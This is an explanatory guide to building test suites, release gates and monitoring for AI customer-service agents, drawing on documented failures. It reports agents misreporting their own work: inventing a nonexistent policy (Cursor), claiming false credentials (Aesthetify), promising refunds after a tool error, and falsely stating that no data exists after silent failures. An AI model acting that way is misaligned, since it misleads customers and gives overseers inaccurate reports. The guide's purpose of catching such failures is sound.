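# Testing and monitoring AI customer-service agents: test cases from past failures, release thresholds and drift detection

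## What a customer-service agent does and how it goes wrong

An AI customer-service agent is a language model that a company has given instructions, company documents and software tools so that it can talk to customers and act for them. Older chatbots mostly matched questions to stock replies, whereas an agent writes its own and can also look up an account, change a booking or issue a refund. Companies can now buy such agents ready-made. At the start of December, PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud business had added refund handling to the software it sells to customer-service departments. An agent can therefore send a wrong payment along with a wrong reply, which is the main reason to test each version before release and monitor it afterwards.

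### The parts of an agent

The language model takes in text and produces text. Most companies rent it from a provider instead of training it themselves. The instructions, which engineers call the prompt, set out the agent's role, its manner, the order in which it should ask for information and what it must not do. The documents contain details such as the returns policy and delivery terms, and a search step fetches the passages relevant to the customer's question. Tools are ordinary programs that run when the model requests them. The last part is a rule for escalation, which means handing a conversation over to a member of staff.

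*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. It routes cases to the right team and does not pay refunds. Much of its design is plain written instructions, arranged in four blocks (role, standards of behaviour, order of questioning, prohibitions) that include the text of the bank's internal policies. A separate model looks for signs that the chat should end and a person should take over, such as a customer who seems vulnerable. In tests, more than nine in ten of the handovers it triggered were warranted, and it triggered more than nine in ten of those that were needed. However, the testers used set trigger phrases, which a distressed customer may not use.

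From 1 January 2027, California will also require businesses to try to connect customers in the state to a person within 15 minutes or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### One refund request, step by step

The retailer in this example and all its figures are invented. Its customer-service agent handles 20,000 conversations a week and escalates 3,000 of them. The agent has two tools, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

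The program that hosts the agent sends the model the instructions, the customer's message and a description of each tool. The model produces a reply asking for the order number and the email address on the account. Once the customer has given both, the model produces a short structured request to run the order tool with that number. The model cannot open the database itself, so the host program reads the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation. The result lists one kettle, priced at $40 and delivered 12 days ago. A search of the company's documents finds the returns policy, under which damaged goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days and anything above $200 goes to staff. The model then requests the refund tool, with the order number and the amount. The tool returns a confirmation, and the agent writes to the customer that $40 is on its way. The host program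 saves the messages, tool calls, tool results and model version in a single record called the trace.

Nearly every step can go wrong while the conversation still reads well. The search can bring back last year's policy. The model can write $400 instead of $40. The agent can promise a refund even though the refund tool returned an error. It can also skip the email check and read out someone else's order, which is a prohibited action, meaning one the agent must never take, whatever the customer wants.

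*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which proposes a method for specifying and checking company agents, describes a less obvious failure. An order lookup times out, and the agent treats the missing record as proof that no order exists. It then politely refuses the customer's request without any basis. According to Song, the agent should either admit that it could not get the record or escalate the case and state what is missing.

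### Why ordinary software tests fall short

Testing an agent has very little in common with testing conventional software. A conventional test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with the one right answer. If the program passes today, it will pass tomorrow unless someone changes the code.

A language model builds its reply in small pieces of text and draws each piece from a range of likely continuations, so the same message can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in the next. Suppose the agent handles the cracked kettle correctly nine times in ten. A single run will most likely pass, but if 400 customers a week bring a complaint of that kind, about 40 of them will get the wrong treatment. Testers therefore run the same case several times and count the passes. A test case consists of a starting situation, a customer goal and a rule for what counts as a pass. Each run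 of it is called a trial.

Customers also ask the same question in different words, and the agent's answers can differ. On 3 April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic clinic, three plain questions about whether its two best-known doctors were medical specialists. The chatbot called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. They held no specialist title, and the last two titles do not exist. The web texts and FAQs that the clinic had supplied contained no such claim. These facts come from a judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case. The clinic argued that it could not have foreseen the answers. The judges replied that would-be patients were bound to ask about qualifications, and that the clinic could reasonably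 have made sure the answers were correct before launching the chatbot. They left open whether a company is also responsible for replies that a user provokes with loaded questions. The law firm CMS, in *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), dates the ruling to 12 May 2026 and reports that in June it was not final, with an appeal allowed.

An agent can handle the same request correctly in several ways. With the kettle, it might refund the customer at once, or offer a replacement and give a refund if the customer declines, and it can word either reply in many ways. A test that requires a word-for-word match with a reference answer would fail nearly all of these correct replies. Song therefore defines the expected result as a set of acceptable outcomes, any of which passes. The set can include an honest "I can't confirm that" or a handover to staff.

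An agent can also go wrong because of changes that nobody on its team made. The model's provider may retire a version, a policy owner may edit a document, or another department may rename a field in the order database. Song argues that such changes cause more of the trouble than randomness does. The paper has no experiment to support that ranking, but the mechanism is easy to follow. If the retailer's policy owner cuts the 30-day refund window to 14 days on a Friday, the agent's behaviour should change that day even though the code hasn't. An old test that passes only if the agent refunds a 20-day-old kettle is then wrong.

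Atreya and colleagues tested their triage design with five models, all since superseded, and measured how much more accurately each sorted cases than the bank's old phone menu. The gain was 20.0% with Claude Sonnet 3 and 30.6% with GPT 5, and their confidence intervals do not overlap. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal, but individual cases can get worse even when average accuracy improves.

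A line added to a long prompt to fix one case may break another, because every sentence in the prompt can affect every reply. The clinic Aesthetify, for example, added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. These changes stopped the false claims. But the clinic had also advertised staff doctors who did hold specialist titles, some of whom have since left, and the filter presumably blocks true answers about them too.

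### Failures on record

In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother had died. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's bereavement page, which the reply linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

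Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. The chatbot contradicted a current company document, which is about the easiest kind of failure to test for because the document already contained the right answer.

The Hamm judges likewise refused to treat a chatbot as a third party. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm DLA Piper, found no similar American decision as of June, but cites a 2025 California statute that bars defendants from using the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

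The support bot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, made up a policy on a subject that no company document covered. In April 2025 users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune, in *A customer support AI went rogue*, that Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. eWeek quotes the email, which described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts. By then some users had reported cancelling their subscriptions.

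The bot was asked a question with no known answer and made up a rule. Escalating the question would have served the customer better and alerted an engineer to the bug sooner. Tests drawn only from a company's documents tend to miss this kind of failure, because someone has to think to ask about what the documents leave out.

Both of those failures were false statements, but the 2026 case involved a harmful action. The Decoder reported that attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted account-recovery system, which sent password-reset links to email addresses it had not verified. The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support*. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* list 20,225 people affected. SecurityWeek noted that the true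 number may be lower because the rightful owners may have requested some of the resets. Meta disabled the chatbot and made the affected users reset their passwords.

*Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) quotes a letter to the regulator in which Meta's lawyer, Amber Hannah, wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug. A conversation can go exactly as designed while the software behind it fails to check who is asking, and a test that grades only the agent's words would miss that failure. The retailer's refund tool could have the same flaw, so the tool itself should refuse to refund an order that does not belong to the customer in the chat, whatever the model requests.

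### Before release and after it

In offline evaluation, the team runs a new version of the agent on its collection of test cases, called the suite, before release. Stand-ins replace the order database and the refund system so that no real money moves. Online evaluation uses conversations with real customers after release. Reviewers read a sample of traces, and the team tracks counts such as refunds per day and escalations per hour.

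A failure in offline testing harms nobody, and the team can repeat the run as often as it likes, but the test suite contains only situations that somebody thought to write down. Live conversations contain whatever customers ask, but each failure there has already reached a customer and may go unnoticed for a long time. Meta's breach ran for 44 days. Moffatt's chat took place on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot on 5 February 2023. Three days later, an Air Canada employee conceded the "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

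Testing before release and monitoring of live conversations inform each other. When a live conversation goes wrong, a reviewer finds the trace, and an engineer turns it into a test case with the customer's situation and a rule for what the agent should have done. The team then changes the instructions, a document or a tool, and runs the new version against the new case and all the old ones. A release gate blocks any version whose results fall short of stated levels. A version that passes goes to a small share of customers first. Song includes the same step of turning live traces into new test scenarios, with sensitive details removed. Monitoring continues after release because of drift, which means that customers' questions, the right answers and the agent's behaviour all change over time.

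The invented retailer has 200 test cases in its suite. Careful review shows that its agent makes a serious error, meaning a wrong action or a materially wrong statement to a customer, in 1.6% of its 20,000 weekly conversations, or 320 a week. The managers' dashboard is more likely to show containment, the share of conversations that end without an escalation, which is 85%, or 17,000 a week. That 85% includes customers who got their refund, those who gave up, and those who believed a wrong answer. As far as the ruling shows, Moffatt's chat ended without a handover and led to a flight booking, so it would have counted as contained.

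## Choosing past failures from escalation logs

The invented retailer's agent hands 3,000 conversations a week to staff, and each handover leaves an entry in the escalation log. The log is the obvious source of test material because staff have already read each conversation and dealt with the customer, so there is often a record of both what went wrong and the right outcome.

### What the log holds

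*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent handing over a task pass on the original request word for word, what it has tried, the reason for escalating, the saved state of the task and a suggested next step. Products vary in how much of this staff receive. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole history in one email thread, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary. A summary helps the person taking over but is a poor basis for a test, because it may repeat the agent's misunderstanding as fact. Testers need the trace and a record of what staff did next.

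Many entries in an escalation log record no failure by the agent. The agent may have been right to hand over, as with a $350 refund that is above the retailer's $200 limit. Some customers ask for a person in their first message, whether or not the agent could have helped them. Sometimes a tool breaks and the agent can't look up the order. Other entries do record a mistake, such as when the agent misquotes the returns policy until the customer demands a person.

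Most test cases should come from the agent's mistakes. The suite should also include a few correct handovers, because otherwise a team can tune its agent until it no longer escalates when it should. The system in *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which retrains small models on their production errors, combines each set of failures with 30% to 100% as many examples that the model got right, to catch fixes that break something else. One or two cases are enough for customers who simply want to talk to a person, since the right response hardly varies. Tool failures should go to the engineers who run the tool, but what the agent told the customer in the meantime can make a good test.

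Some tool failures are easy to misclassify because they produce no error message. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined what agents do when a tool returns an empty result without an error. In 94 runs that ended this way, the agent tried another search term 11 times and never recovered the data. In 41% of silent failures, the agent falsely reported that nothing existed, and in 28% it did so without hedging. Someone who sorts the log by searching for error codes would wrongly attribute these failures to the agent.

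A correct handover can still reveal something that needs fixing. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to answer records a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a lack of authority. If the retailer's agent escalates 80 questions about gift cards in a week for lack of evidence, the retailer probably needs a document about gift cards more than a test.

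The log also leaves out conversations that the agent should have escalated but didn't. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, distinguishes whether a conversation warranted escalation from whether the agent escalated it. SCOPE doesn't count giving out a phone number as an escalation, so an agent that tells a distressed customer to ring the helpline leaves no entry in the log either.

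### Wrong answers that customers accept

The most serious gap in the log is wrong answers that customers believe. Suppose careful review finds a serious error in 5% of the retailer's 3,000 escalated conversations and in 1% of the other 17,000 (both rates are invented). The log would then contain 150 errors and miss 170, or 53% of the total, even though an escalated conversation is five times as likely to contain an error.

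The number of errors in the log can fall even when the agent makes just as many. Suppose a new version words its answers more firmly, and 50 of the 150 customers who used to object now accept its wrong answers. The log then contains 100 serious errors, a drop of a third, but the agent still makes 320 a week. A team that relies on the log both to build its whole test suite and to judge success would call this an improvement.

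It is hard to measure how often people let errors pass. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some kind of failure in about 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12% were plainly visible. One common pattern was a confident wrong answer that the user accepted, as Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot.

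Those figures probably overstate the problem for customer service. Most of the conversations were a single question and answer, so the user had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The conversations also covered everything from fiction to programming, and a customer waiting for $40 has more reason to complain than someone who dislikes a poem. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions, and failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so hardly any failure could have been visible.

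Interviews suggest some reasons why people stay silent. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described accepting an imperfect answer under time pressure and fixing it themselves. Inexperienced users often gave up, and some had not known they could give feedback.

### Records that fill the gap

Repeat contacts take the least work to add. If a customer writes again about the same order within, say, 14 days, a reviewer should read the earlier conversation even if it ended politely. This search would have found Moffatt's conversation, because he applied to Air Canada for the refund six days after the chat. Complaints, including those that arrive by letter, through a bank or on social media, cover cases where the customer takes longer to come back.

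Escalation logs tend to miss errors in the customer's favour, because someone who receives a $400 refund for a $40 kettle is unlikely to ask for a member of staff. Reversed refunds and other corrections in the finance records show these errors.

All of these records depend on somebody noticing the error. Random review can also find errors that nobody noticed, but it is slow. A reviewer who read 300 of the retailer's contained conversations would find three serious errors on average, compared with 15 in 300 escalated ones.

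Software can help reviewers decide what else to read. *TRACE* (2026) scores conversations for signs of dissatisfaction. A thumbs-down, a failed tool call or an abrupt exit sends a conversation directly to diagnosis. Subtler signs, such as rephrasing a question or changing the subject, have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. The program multiplies each weight by its confidence that the sign is present, and sends the conversation to diagnosis if the highest product is at least 0.7. Because only the highest product counts, signs weighted 0.5 can never trigger a review, however many appear together. The scoring also misses customers who happily accept a wrong answer, since they show no signs of dissatisfaction.

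*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, uses a model to rank customer-service conversations for closer inspection. Low satisfaction, a long exchange or repeated requests for a person can raise a conversation's score but do not prove a failure. Models also do the inspection, covering the highest-scoring conversations, some borderline ones and some with low scores or of rare types. Without that last group, they would keep finding kinds of failure that were already known. The sample overrepresents failures by design, so estimating an overall error rate from it requires weighting the results.

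### From a conversation to a labelled failure

Triage begins with removing personal data. The reviewer or a program replaces names, addresses, order numbers and card details throughout the trace, including in tool results, before the conversation goes to an outside model or into a shared test file. Each name has to get the same replacement throughout, and different names have to get different ones. Jiang and colleagues publish a refund conversation in which the agent confuses two restaurants, which they call "Merchant A" and "Merchant B". Replacing both names with "merchant" would have hidden the error.

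The next step is to find where the conversation first went wrong, which is often well before the handover. In the Keeta case, a customer had paid Merchant A for an order that was never confirmed, and gave the agent the restaurant's name. The agent looked up an old order from Merchant B and reported that it had been delivered. When the customer objected, the agent acknowledged the correction but displayed the Merchant B order again. The customer confirmed it, and staff then had to take over. In the log, the transfer would begin at the 13th of 15 entries, but the first mistake was at the sixth. A test that started at the handover would miss that mistake and check only how the agent ends the conversation.

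Jiang and colleagues also describe a conversation in which the agent seemed to fail but acted correctly. An impatient customer asked several times about a refund, and the agent never gave its status and displayed an order from the wrong restaurant. But the lookup tool had returned no order number, and in that case the agent's instructions allow it only to ask the customer to pick the order. The displayed order was a suggestion from the order picker. A reviewer who judged the conversation by the customer's mood would have added a test that penalizes the agent for following its instructions.

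Models can help find the first wrong step, but not reliably enough to work alone. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this task, on which GPT-4o named the exact step at most about 26% of the time. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces the failure back to its source. It found the exact step in up to 52.7% of the 184 failures in that benchmark. On 300 text traces from a newer benchmark it reached 80.3%, but researchers had planted those errors, and even simple methods got about 70%. Neither benchmark consists of customer-service conversations. The 52.7% figure is probably the better guide to an escalation log, because nobody planted the failures in it, so a person should check the step before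 anyone writes a test around it.

The reviewer then labels the cause. Jiang and colleagues distinguish five: a wrong decision by the model, faulty instructions or policy text, a fault in a tool or the surrounding software, a mistake by the reviewer, and an outage. When the earliest fault lies in a tool, they send the case to the tool's engineers even if the model also erred later, because the model was then working from bad information. This rule can be hard to apply. In the Merchant B case, the lookup tool itself returned the old order, and Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the tool or the model was to blame. Where possible, they replay the conversation and change one part at a time. Otherwise they allow the label "unknown", which seems wiser than guessing.

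Support staff can do some of the labelling while they take over a conversation. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace that shows staff the masked question, the agent's attempted answer and up to 50 help articles its search found. Staff can apply labels that each lead to a different repair: the right article was there but ranked too low, a business rule misled the agent, the agent chose badly from good evidence, or no article covered the question.

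Such a diagnosis can save a team from fixing the wrong part. For 309 past queries, the search found the right article in its top 50 results about 97% of the time but ranked it first only 56% of the time, even after re-ranking. Replacing the model that made the final choice changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Wu and colleagues therefore retrained the ranking step, and the share of correct sessions in a separate set of 200 rose from 86.5% to 88.5%. This gain of four sessions is too small to prove much, but they had good reason to work on the ranking.

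The next step is to group similar failures, because 60 versions of one failure do not need 60 tests. In *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), GPT-5 diagnosed the 100 customer-service chats with the lowest satisfaction scores, a program clustered the diagnoses, and a doctoral student checked the result. Misunderstanding the customer or missing key information made up 44% of the failures, and sticking to the chatbot's own agenda made up 25%. Repeated questions and poor steering accounted for the rest. These shares describe only unhappy customers. When Jiang and colleagues select failures for retraining, they usually keep at most two examples of each repeated-handover pattern and five of each kind of formulaic sympathy. Similar limits make sense for a test suite.

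Finally, the team ranks the groups by frequency and harm. Counts from the log alone can produce the wrong order, as in these invented weekly figures for the retailer:

| Failure | In the log | Outside it (estimate) | Total | Cost per case | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent quotes an old returns window | 10 | 68 | 78 | $40 | $3,120 |
| Agent promises a refund that never goes through | 60 | 10 | 70 | $40 | $2,800 |
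| Agent refunds too much | 1 | 14 | 15 | $100 | $1,500 |

Customers notice a missing refund, but few question the returns window they are given, so missing refunds dominate the log. The estimate of 68 returns-window errors comes from a random review of 500 contained conversations, which found two. That is a rate of 0.4%, applied to 17,000 conversations. Two errors support only a rough estimate, but assuming there were none would be less accurate. Prohibited actions are ranked regardless of frequency. If the agent reads out another customer's address even once, that failure goes to the top of the list.

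The team can turn a group into a test once it has a confirmed error, a corrected outcome and enough of the original record to grade a new attempt. Pioneer Agent applies much the same conditions and also requires at least three categories of failure in each set.

### Mining ordinary calls

A company that has just launched an agent has few failures to choose from, but it may have years of conversations between customers and staff. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dialpad, which sells business phone and contact-center software, built a benchmark from such an archive.

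They took calls from three large customers in each of ten industries, about 350,000 transcripts in all, and removed personal data before sharing any with outside models. A language model listed the steps the human agent took in each call. A clustering program grouped similar sequences into 858 clusters, and the model wrote a typical workflow for each. The model then wrote instructions for each cluster from a sample of at most ten transcripts. An automatic check for missing steps, contradictions and unsafe disclosures cut the 858 to 130, and experts reviewed those and kept 80.

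The model used the 80 workflows to generate 1,800 candidate scenarios, each with an invented customer, a goal and a manner such as vague or frustrated. GPT-5.5 played them through, and another model rated the conversations. Laskar and colleagues kept the 500 top-rated scenarios among those GPT-5.5 could complete.

Unlike a list of failures, the archive shows what customers commonly need. But a small sample of transcripts can easily miss rare exceptions. If a complication occurs in one call in 100, a sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including it. The transcripts also don't contain mistakes specific to AI agents, such as inventing a policy, because human agents handled the calls.

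The final filter is more questionable. It discards scenarios that a strong model can't complete, since they may be broken, perhaps because they need a tool that doesn't exist. But the filter can't separate broken scenarios from those that are fair but difficult, and the 1,300 it discarded probably include both kinds. The remaining scenarios are not easy, since the best of the 17 models tested passed only 45% on average across five automatic judges, but nobody knows how much harder the discarded ones were. The filter would be a bad choice for a suite of past failures because it would tend to remove the cases that today's agents get wrong. A better method is to give a person the scenarios that the model failed and discard only those that the person can't complete either.

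### What complaints add

Complaints are useful because they show how a conversation can end in agreement and still go badly. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,500 scenarios built from customers' public complaints to companies on X, taken from a 2017 dataset. It covers airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery.

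The original messages were short, so the researchers used the facts in each to reconstruct a plausible sequence of events, what the customer wanted, and what the company's records would show. They produced 14,373 candidates, about 87% of which met their criteria for coherence and realism, and picked the final 2,500 by hand. A language model plays the customer and reveals the details gradually, depending on how the agent responds.

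The agents tended to offer compensation before they understood the complaint. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had disclosed about 19% of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its first offer in its opening reply in 31% of conversations and in its second reply in another 48%. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more money overall than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but received lower marks for its handling.

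When the agents had all the information from the start, they handled the cases better and offered somewhat more money. An early offer may therefore be too small rather than too generous, or it may leave the real problem unsolved. The study did not compare the agents with human staff, who may also offer vouchers early, and its scenarios did not include full company policies, some of which might permit an immediate credit.

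At the retailer, a customer whose kettle sparked might accept a $10 credit offered in the agent's first reply and leave. The conversation would count as contained, and nobody would learn about the sparks. A test based on this complaint should require the agent to find out what happened before it offers any money.

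## Rebuilding a failed conversation as a repeatable test

Resending the customer's messages to the agent seldom reproduces a failure reliably, even when a reviewer has already found the first wrong step in the trace. A rerun without the failure does not mean the problem is gone.

### Why a rerun goes differently

Part of the reason is the model's randomness. Engineers can reduce it with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely continuation. In practice the output still varies, which Song attributes to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way providers process requests in batches. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature zero. The runs matched for the first 93 tokens, or word fragments. Then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". They called different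 tools, and only one solved the task.

An early difference in the agent's replies also changes what the customer writes. If the agent originally asked for an order number but asks for a photo of the damage in the rerun, the customer will send a photo instead, and the rest of the old conversation will no longer fit.

The company's data will have changed too. By the time anyone reruns the cracked-kettle conversation, staff have probably refunded the customer. The order lookup then shows the refund, so the agent rightly declines to pay again. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes more generally that a repeated run is a different experiment unless the tester keeps the database, the clock and the human replies the same.

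In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures recur. They restarted 536 failed runs by teams of agents doing web tasks, each three times from scratch at temperature zero. The same failure recurred in 68% of the reruns, and 41% of the failures recurred in all three. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once when repeated.

Those agents failed 89% of their tasks to begin with. A customer-service agent fails much less often, which makes its failures harder to reproduce. If the invented retailer's agent mishandles the cracked kettle one time in ten, three reruns will all go well 73% of the time, even if nothing about the agent has changed. An engineer who had edited the instructions before the reruns would probably credit the edit.

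### Three ways to rebuild it

The simplest reconstruction plays back the tools' recorded answers in their original sequence. Suppose that in the failed conversation the agent looked up the kettle order and then searched for the returns policy. If a new version of the agent searches for the policy first, the playback gives it the order record. When it then looks up the order, it gets the policy text. The change in sequence is harmless, because neither lookup changes anything in the company's systems, but the test fails because the agent received the wrong answer to each lookup. Song describes the same problem in an agent that reviews product comments.

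Fixed-order playback suits code whose sequence of calls can't change, such as a program that makes one lookup and formats one reply. It also helps with stepping through an incident to see what input the agent received.

Having each tool always return the same answer, whatever the sequence of calls, avoids the mix-up. *PRISM* (2026) does this while feeding the agent a fixed customer script turn by turn, and describes the result as a test of the prompt's logic rather than of the tools. However, an order-lookup tool with only one answer returns the kettle order for any order number, so an agent that looks up the wrong order would still pass.

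A test double replaces a live tool during a test and returns controlled answers. Song recommends doubles that choose each answer based on the request's arguments and the current state of the simulated session. Looking up the kettle's order number then returns the kettle order at any point in the conversation, and once the agent has issued a refund, the same lookup shows the order as refunded.

Matching has to allow for some variation. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, using tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. On average, the sequence of tools was 87% alike between runs, but the arguments, such as search terms and dates, were only 69% alike. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran at temperature 1, so newer ones may vary less. Inconsistent choices of tool were significantly linked with failure,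 but inconsistent arguments were not. A double can therefore be lenient about how the agent words a policy search, but it should be strict about order numbers and refund amounts, where one wrong digit matters.

Song also wants the doubles to keep the real data's missing fields, conflicting records and errors, and to distinguish a search that found no order from a search that failed. Without that distinction, nobody could test whether the agent mistakes a timeout for proof that an order doesn't exist.

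Test doubles fit most past failures at the retailer, where a conversation involves a few predictable lookups and perhaps one refund. When the agent's actions have consequences several steps later, test doubles become awkward and a full simulated environment is worth building. Jiang and colleagues built one for Keeta that contains a small working model of the food-delivery business. A refund exists only if the simulator has executed it, so an agent that just tells the customer "I've refunded you" changes nothing. Repeating a request doesn't trigger a second payment. When a conversation has to wait, say for a refund review, the simulator moves its clock forward until the review finishes. Keeta's simulator regenerates the test cases whenever the company's policy changes, then freezes them so that every candidate faces the same set. The set had 559 cases in the reported experiments.

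Somebody has to write and maintain those business rules. Having a language model make up the tools' answers takes less work. Laskar and colleagues did this for 281 of Dialpad's tools, with software that checks the agent's inputs, simulates failures on request and stores earlier answers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the Brazilian bank Nubank, with no database behind the tools. The model's answers have to stay consistent within a conversation, so a card record that the agent looks up twice must not change unless something happened in between.

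At Nubank, the simulation caught tool-call failures before customers encountered them, although most of the engineering work went into fitting the simulation to the bank's tools. The simulation cannot test how the real systems behave, including whether a change to a customer's record persists. The model may also invent a wrong record. Fixed records seem safer for test cases that can block a release.

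### Replaying a refund up to the mistake

A team that has fixed one part of the agent may want everything before that part to stay exactly as it was. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present a program that does this using a method they call cut-point replay. In one of their incidents, the refund amount matched the order number. If the retailer's kettle order were number 48213, the customer would receive $48,213 instead of $40.

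The agent in the incident calls the model, then the refund tool, then the model again. Chronicle records each point where a run could go differently, which means every model call, tool call and choice of next step. Each record contains the input, the output and details such as the model version, and Chronicle removes secrets before saving it. Records are labeled by name and occurrence, so the two model calls become `agent[1]` and `agent[2]`.

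The fix is a cap on refunds, built into the refund tool. To test it, Chronicle replays the recorded response to the first model call, so the tool receives the same faulty request as in the incident. The tool then runs live with its new code, followed by a live second model call. The test asserts that the cap blocked the refund, so it fails with the old tool, which lets the refund through, and passes with the capped one.

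Replaying the whole conversation would not work here because the recording includes the old tool's response, a completed refund. The test would find that refund no matter how good the new code was.

Chawla and Koul tried the method on six incidents, including a payment in the wrong currency and the deletion of a live file. In all six, the test failed on the faulty tool and passed on both the fixed tool and a harmless edit. They then made 192 small alterations to the fixed tools, such as changing a comparison sign or a constant. The cut-point tests caught 51, while a baseline that replayed everything caught none.

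The tests caught only 51 of the 192 alterations, but none of the 141 they missed let the recorded unsafe action through. Of those 141, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label, and still blocked the action.

The 110 do point to a weakness, because each recording contains only one input. Suppose the retailer's cap is $200 and a programmer accidentally changes it to $2,000. The tool still blocks a refund of $48,213, so the test passes. Two more cases, with refunds of $200 and $201, would catch the error. Even the correct cap would allow a $150 refund on a $40 kettle, so the tool should also compare the refund with the price paid.

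The evidence for the method has other weaknesses. Chawla and Koul made up the six incidents and wrote the fixes and the tests together. They also replaced the models with programs that always give the same reply, so even the "live" model call could not vary. Their results show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would work on a company's own failures. Chronicle stops if the agent calls a recorded step more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect some changes in sequence. If the agent looked up two orders and a new version looks them up in reverse, each lookup would return the other order's record without warning.

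This kind of cut-point test checks the refund tool, not the model's decision to request $48,213. If the team had tried to fix the problem in the agent's instructions, replaying `agent[1]` would hide the effect of the change, so the cut would have to come earlier, just before the model's mistake.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for a BMW driver-assistance prototype. A script first takes the model's place, greeting the driver, checking the car and reporting that all is well. The driver then asks for winter tires, the live model takes over, and the test checks that it books the right appointment. In the Keeta conversation where the agent confused two restaurants, the replay would cover the first five entries and the live model would take over at the sixth.

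Replaying the steps before a failure exactly as they happened makes the failure easier to reproduce, but what the agent does next can still vary. When Luan and colleagues did this, the same failure recurred in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full reruns. Most of their replays covered only two or three steps. When they replayed nine or more, the gain over a full rerun was about 26 percentage points.

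### One complete case

A finished test case specifies the starting point and the rule for passing, but lets the conversation in between vary. The example below is for the retailer, and both are invented. It tests a common failure from the escalation log, in which the agent promises a refund that never goes through.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Date and policy | The simulated date is 10 November 2026. Damaged goods qualify for a full refund within 30 days of delivery, and anything above $200 goes to staff. |
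| Starting database | One customer account has two orders: 48213, a $40 kettle delivered on 29 October, and 47960, a $65 toaster delivered on 12 September. Neither has been refunded. |
| Tool behavior | The first refund request returns an error and pays nothing. Later requests work. |
| Customer's goal | The customer wants $40 back for the kettle and will decline a replacement. |
| Opening message | "My kettle arrived broken and I want my money back." |
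| Facts withheld until asked | The order number, the email address on the account, and what is wrong with the kettle (a cracked lid). |
| Reaction to news | If the agent admits that the refund failed, the customer asks what happens next. |
| Permitted outcome A | The agent tries again, the database shows one $40 refund on order 48213, and the agent confirms it. |
| Permitted outcome B | The database shows no refund, the agent says plainly that the payment has not gone through, and it escalates with the order number and the amount. |
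| Forbidden actions | Revealing order details before the email address matches; saying that a refund is on its way when none exists; refunding the toaster; refunding more than $40 in total. |

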